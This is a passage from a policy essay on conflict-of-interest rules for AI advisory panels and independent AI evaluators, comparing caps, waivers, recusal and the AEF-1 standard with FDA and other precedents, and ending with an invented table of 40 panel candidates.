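The UN did not adopt the cap. By a simple count of the biographies, 10 of the 40 members (25%) have a role in a technology company, a larger share than the proposal would have allowed in any working group. The proposal would have barred all ten from the main committee.

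A cap on experts with ties is easy to understand and check, and it guarantees that they stay in the minority. A minority's influence depends on the voting rule. Morse and colleagues want working groups to decide by consensus, so a single member could hold up a text however low the cap is. Their main safeguard is to require that the committee, whose members have no ties, approve each group's report by a two-thirds majority. A cap also treats all ties alike, so three people from the same company would count the same as three from rival companies. A sensible rule for AI would also limit each company to one person.

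### Waivers

A waiver lets someone with a conflict of interest take part because the advisory body needs that person's knowledge. The FDA has the longest record of using waivers, and Congress has both tightened and loosened the rules.

Congress tightened the rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007, two years after members with conflicts of interest swung a vote on COX-2 painkillers. The change followed bad publicity about the FDA's process, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report. The law barred members from meetings that could affect their own or their immediate family's finances, unless the FDA granted a waiver because it considered their expertise essential. It also capped the rate at which the agency could grant these waivers, lowering the cap each year until it reached 75% of the 2007 rate in 2012.

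The share of empty seats then reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year, according to *Conflict of Interest Reform*, an article in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. Congress removed the limits on waivers that year. Pink Sheet expected the change to make seats easier to fill but thought it might not alter the FDA's practice much. FDA officials continued to complain that strict conflict rules made recruitment difficult. Pink Sheet also reported that in 2021 the agency issued six waivers for a single three-day meeting on cancer drugs.

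The vacancies are evidence of harm, but they do not show how much of it the caps caused. Seats also stay empty because appointments are slow or busy specialists decline. The annual report that Congress requires from the FDA could help separate these causes, since it gives the number of vacancies on each committee, nominations received and nominees willing to serve. If plenty of willing nominees were waiting, the cause would be the appointment process rather than a shortage of experts.

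The best part of the FDA's system is that the agency must normally publish, before a meeting, the type and size of any interest it is waiving and its reasons. A reader learns more from one of these notices than from a House witness's disclosure form. It is less clear how officials decide what counts as a conflict, as GAO complained.

AI committees would need conflict-of-interest waivers more often than drug committees do, because so few people without industry ties know how companies build the largest models. Agencies could end up granting waivers routinely. Publishing a reason for each one, including which question only that expert can answer, would make this harder.

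### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

Strict rules can also give a government a pretext to remove advisers whose advice it dislikes. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines for Americans. Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccine policy, said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that replacing every member would restore public trust.

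Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of committee members declaring a conflict of interest fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. By then, personal payments to members, such as consulting fees, had almost disappeared. At 5%, a committee of 17 would include about one member with a declared conflict. The figures could miss ties that members did not declare, but Kennedy did not present evidence of such ties for each of the 17 people.

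Kennedy argued, among other things, that 97% of disclosure forms had contained omissions. That figure came from a 2009 inspector general's report on 2007 forms from outside advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not just this committee. The department's announcement also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest, saying that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

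Kennedy named eight new members two days later. One withdrew during the review of financial holdings. Two others had worked as paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, and such paid work is also a financial interest in the subject.

An AI panel would be even more exposed to this kind of removal. Most AI professors in the Grey Hoodie count had some industry tie, so a minister who disliked a panel's advice could probably find a tie for most of its members. A written threshold that applies before anyone joins, a separate decision on each person, and published reasons for each removal would help. These safeguards can't bind a government willing to ignore them, but they make it easier to tell enforcement of the threshold from a purge.

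### Building expertise outside companies

All of these rules allocate existing experts. Governments can also increase the number of experts, and several have begun to employ their own. In 2023 the UK gave an initial £100 million to the body that became the AI Security Institute. The institute now belongs to a network of ten public institutes and similar bodies, including those of Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has agreed on its first guidance for testing advanced models.

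Staff of such institutes gain experience with frontier models without joining a company, but they still rely on companies for early access and answer to ministers. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary renamed the American institute and changed its brief. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says its work in the network aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. An institute whose direction changes with the government lacks some of the independence that matters to a panel.

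Public computing helps people outside government. The UK spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with some 5,400 advanced AI chips, which opened fully in 2025. Academics can use it to train modest models and study openly released ones in depth. But the largest company clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, so a professor who uses Isambard-AI still won't learn what it is like to train a frontier model.

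Where a panel's evidence comes from matters as well as who is on the panel. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel's preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet its claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Even a panel with no industry ties would have the same problem if it had no other evidence to use.

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, shows one way to produce independent evidence with industry money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have jointly funded it since 1980. One committee chooses the research, another reviews the results, and the funders control neither. The institute's best-known work, published in 2000, reanalysed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry had challenged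 those studies, and the reanalysis broadly confirmed them. This is good evidence that the structure can produce findings a funder dislikes, in contrast to the research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954.

The reanalysis took about three years. An AI model can be obsolete within a year, so a similar reanalysis in AI would need standing teams with access agreed in advance. It would also need a government willing to act as a counterweight to the companies.

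*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adapts the idea to testing by proposing that Congress create a federal clearinghouse. Companies that opt in would pay fees, and the clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign one to each company. Assigning the auditors is the most useful part, since auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues approved a company's accounts more often when they believed the company had hired them. However, a company could decline to opt in, and the clearinghouse would answer to the federal government, whose agencies have lost some of their independence through recent Supreme Court decisions, as Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* borrows a similar approach from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

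For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions instead of earmarked national donations, so that no single government funds a particular piece of work. They also want the panel's scientists clearly separated from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

### AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators

Private organisations that test AI models have written their own independence rules. Governments use these organisations' findings and sometimes pay for their advice. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, according to METR's description of its funding.

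Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve such organisations. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations. It covers access to the model, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, and conflicts of interest. Under the standard, the company being tested must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts.

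A year later, Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the audit of disclosures in social media research, published a detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). It starts with an imaginary evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives their shares to a sibling and starts a testing organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the test, the company offers the evaluator a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

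| Gap | Real case that Bak-Coleman cites | Stricter practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist asks only whether staff work for the company, or a direct competitor, at the time of the test | An evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the form still said "No" | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| The standard bars control by the company under test, but not by its competitors | OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025 | US heart associations count ties to makers of competing products, and bar panel members with such ties from votes they affect |
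| Rules on shares cover spouses and dependants, but not other relatives or friends | None needed for the point | Varies |

The gap on job offers is the most serious. US law treats a prospective employer's interests as the adviser's own once job negotiations begin, so AEF-1's checklist is weaker on this point than the rules for an ordinary member of a federal advisory committee. A clause on recent employment and job talks would burden the Forum's members very little.

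The Goodfire case is less clear. The announcements show an investment and an assessment agreement, but Bak-Coleman notes that they do not disclose whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. A tie to a competitor might also make an evaluator too harsh instead of too lenient.

The criticism applies more to AEF-1's checklist than to the whole standard. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and an honest evaluator would take that to include a job offer. METR seems to have read it that way, since it reported the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report. But the general duty protects the public only when evaluators are candid, whereas a specific question makes a false answer easy to identify.

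Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not address evaluators' wish to be invited back, or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Both problems are real and hard to solve with a checklist. A clearinghouse that assigned the work would remove much of the first. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is mainly about the second, and traces how people and money move between AI companies, charities linked to the effective altruism movement, and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less, and suggests imagining oil companies in place of AI companies.

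The comparison is fair for Transluce's 38%, but less fair when applied to every member. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing from these companies. Transluce recuses staff from evaluating any developer in which they have a significant financial interest, directly or through a spouse. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and discloses when they do. All three regard themselves as independent, so an official who relies on their work should ask for each group's policy on funding and conflicts of interest rather than rely on that description.

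Nobody from the Forum seems to have replied publicly in the two days after the second post appeared, though people involved in the Forum had responded to the first post by pointing to AEF-1. The Forum had also set out a position in September in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. Under its minimum conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The conditions do not mention donors' shares or future jobs.

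Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and it announced employee-like access for a METR team. Such access comes with confidentiality limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings rested on redacted material, which is far more than a professor with an ordinary non-disclosure agreement could do. But a legislature that relied on such experts could not inspect the basis for their conclusions.

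### An invented panel of 40 candidates

In this hypothetical example, a government wants 15 advisers on rules for the most advanced AI models, and 40 suitable people apply. Of these, 28 have an industry tie and 12 have trained a frontier model.

| Closest tie | Candidates | Have trained a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or employee of an AI developer | 6 | 5 |
| Paid adviser or director | 5 | 2 |
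| Shares only | 4 | 2 |
| Past job, with no shares left | 3 | 2 |
| Company grant to the laboratory | 10 | 0 |
| None | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **12** |

The panel will advise on rules for the whole industry, so recusal affects all 15 people with a current job, fee or shareholding. The next table shows how many candidates could draft and vote under each rule.

| Rule | Could draft and vote | Of those, have trained a frontier model |
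|---|---|---|
| Public declarations or a payments register | 40 | 12 |
| Recusal | 25 | 3 |
| Recusal, after the four shareholders sell | 29 | 5 |
| Bar on current jobs and contracts, as on the EU's scientific panel | 29 | 5 |
| The same bar, with up to three exceptions under a cap | 32 | 8 |
| Bar on all current financial interests, with three waivers | 28 | 6 |
| IARC's model: the 15 may only answer questions | 25 | 3, with 9 more answering questions |
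| Bar on any industry tie, past or present | 12 | 1 |

Only the last rule leaves too few people to fill the 15 seats, so a government does not have to choose between a panel full of company employees and no panel. Requiring members to sell their shares leaves as many candidates as the EU's bar does, but the EU's rule lets the four shareholders keep their shares and declare them. If those four refused Hogarth's terms, the pool would fall back to 25 candidates, 3 of them with frontier experience.

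The definition of a tie matters as much as the recusal rule itself. If a company grant to a candidate's laboratory also required recusal, only 15 candidates would remain, and the government would have to appoint all of them to fill the panel.

For a panel that helps to enforce the law against particular companies, combining the EU's bar with IARC's restricted role seems best. Enforcement decisions could then survive a challenge in court, and the panel's members could still question people who have built the systems. For a body that writes broad assessments, such as the UN panel, a cap with published declarations would probably be enough, since no company's case depends on its findings. A committee holding a single hearing rarely has time for either approach, but it could ask for itemised declarations and invite at least one knowledgeable witness with no industry tie.

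The strictest rule would leave only one candidate who has trained a frontier model, because the other eleven candidates without industry ties lack that experience. If three of those eleven had gained it at a public institute, the same rule would leave four candidates who had trained one.
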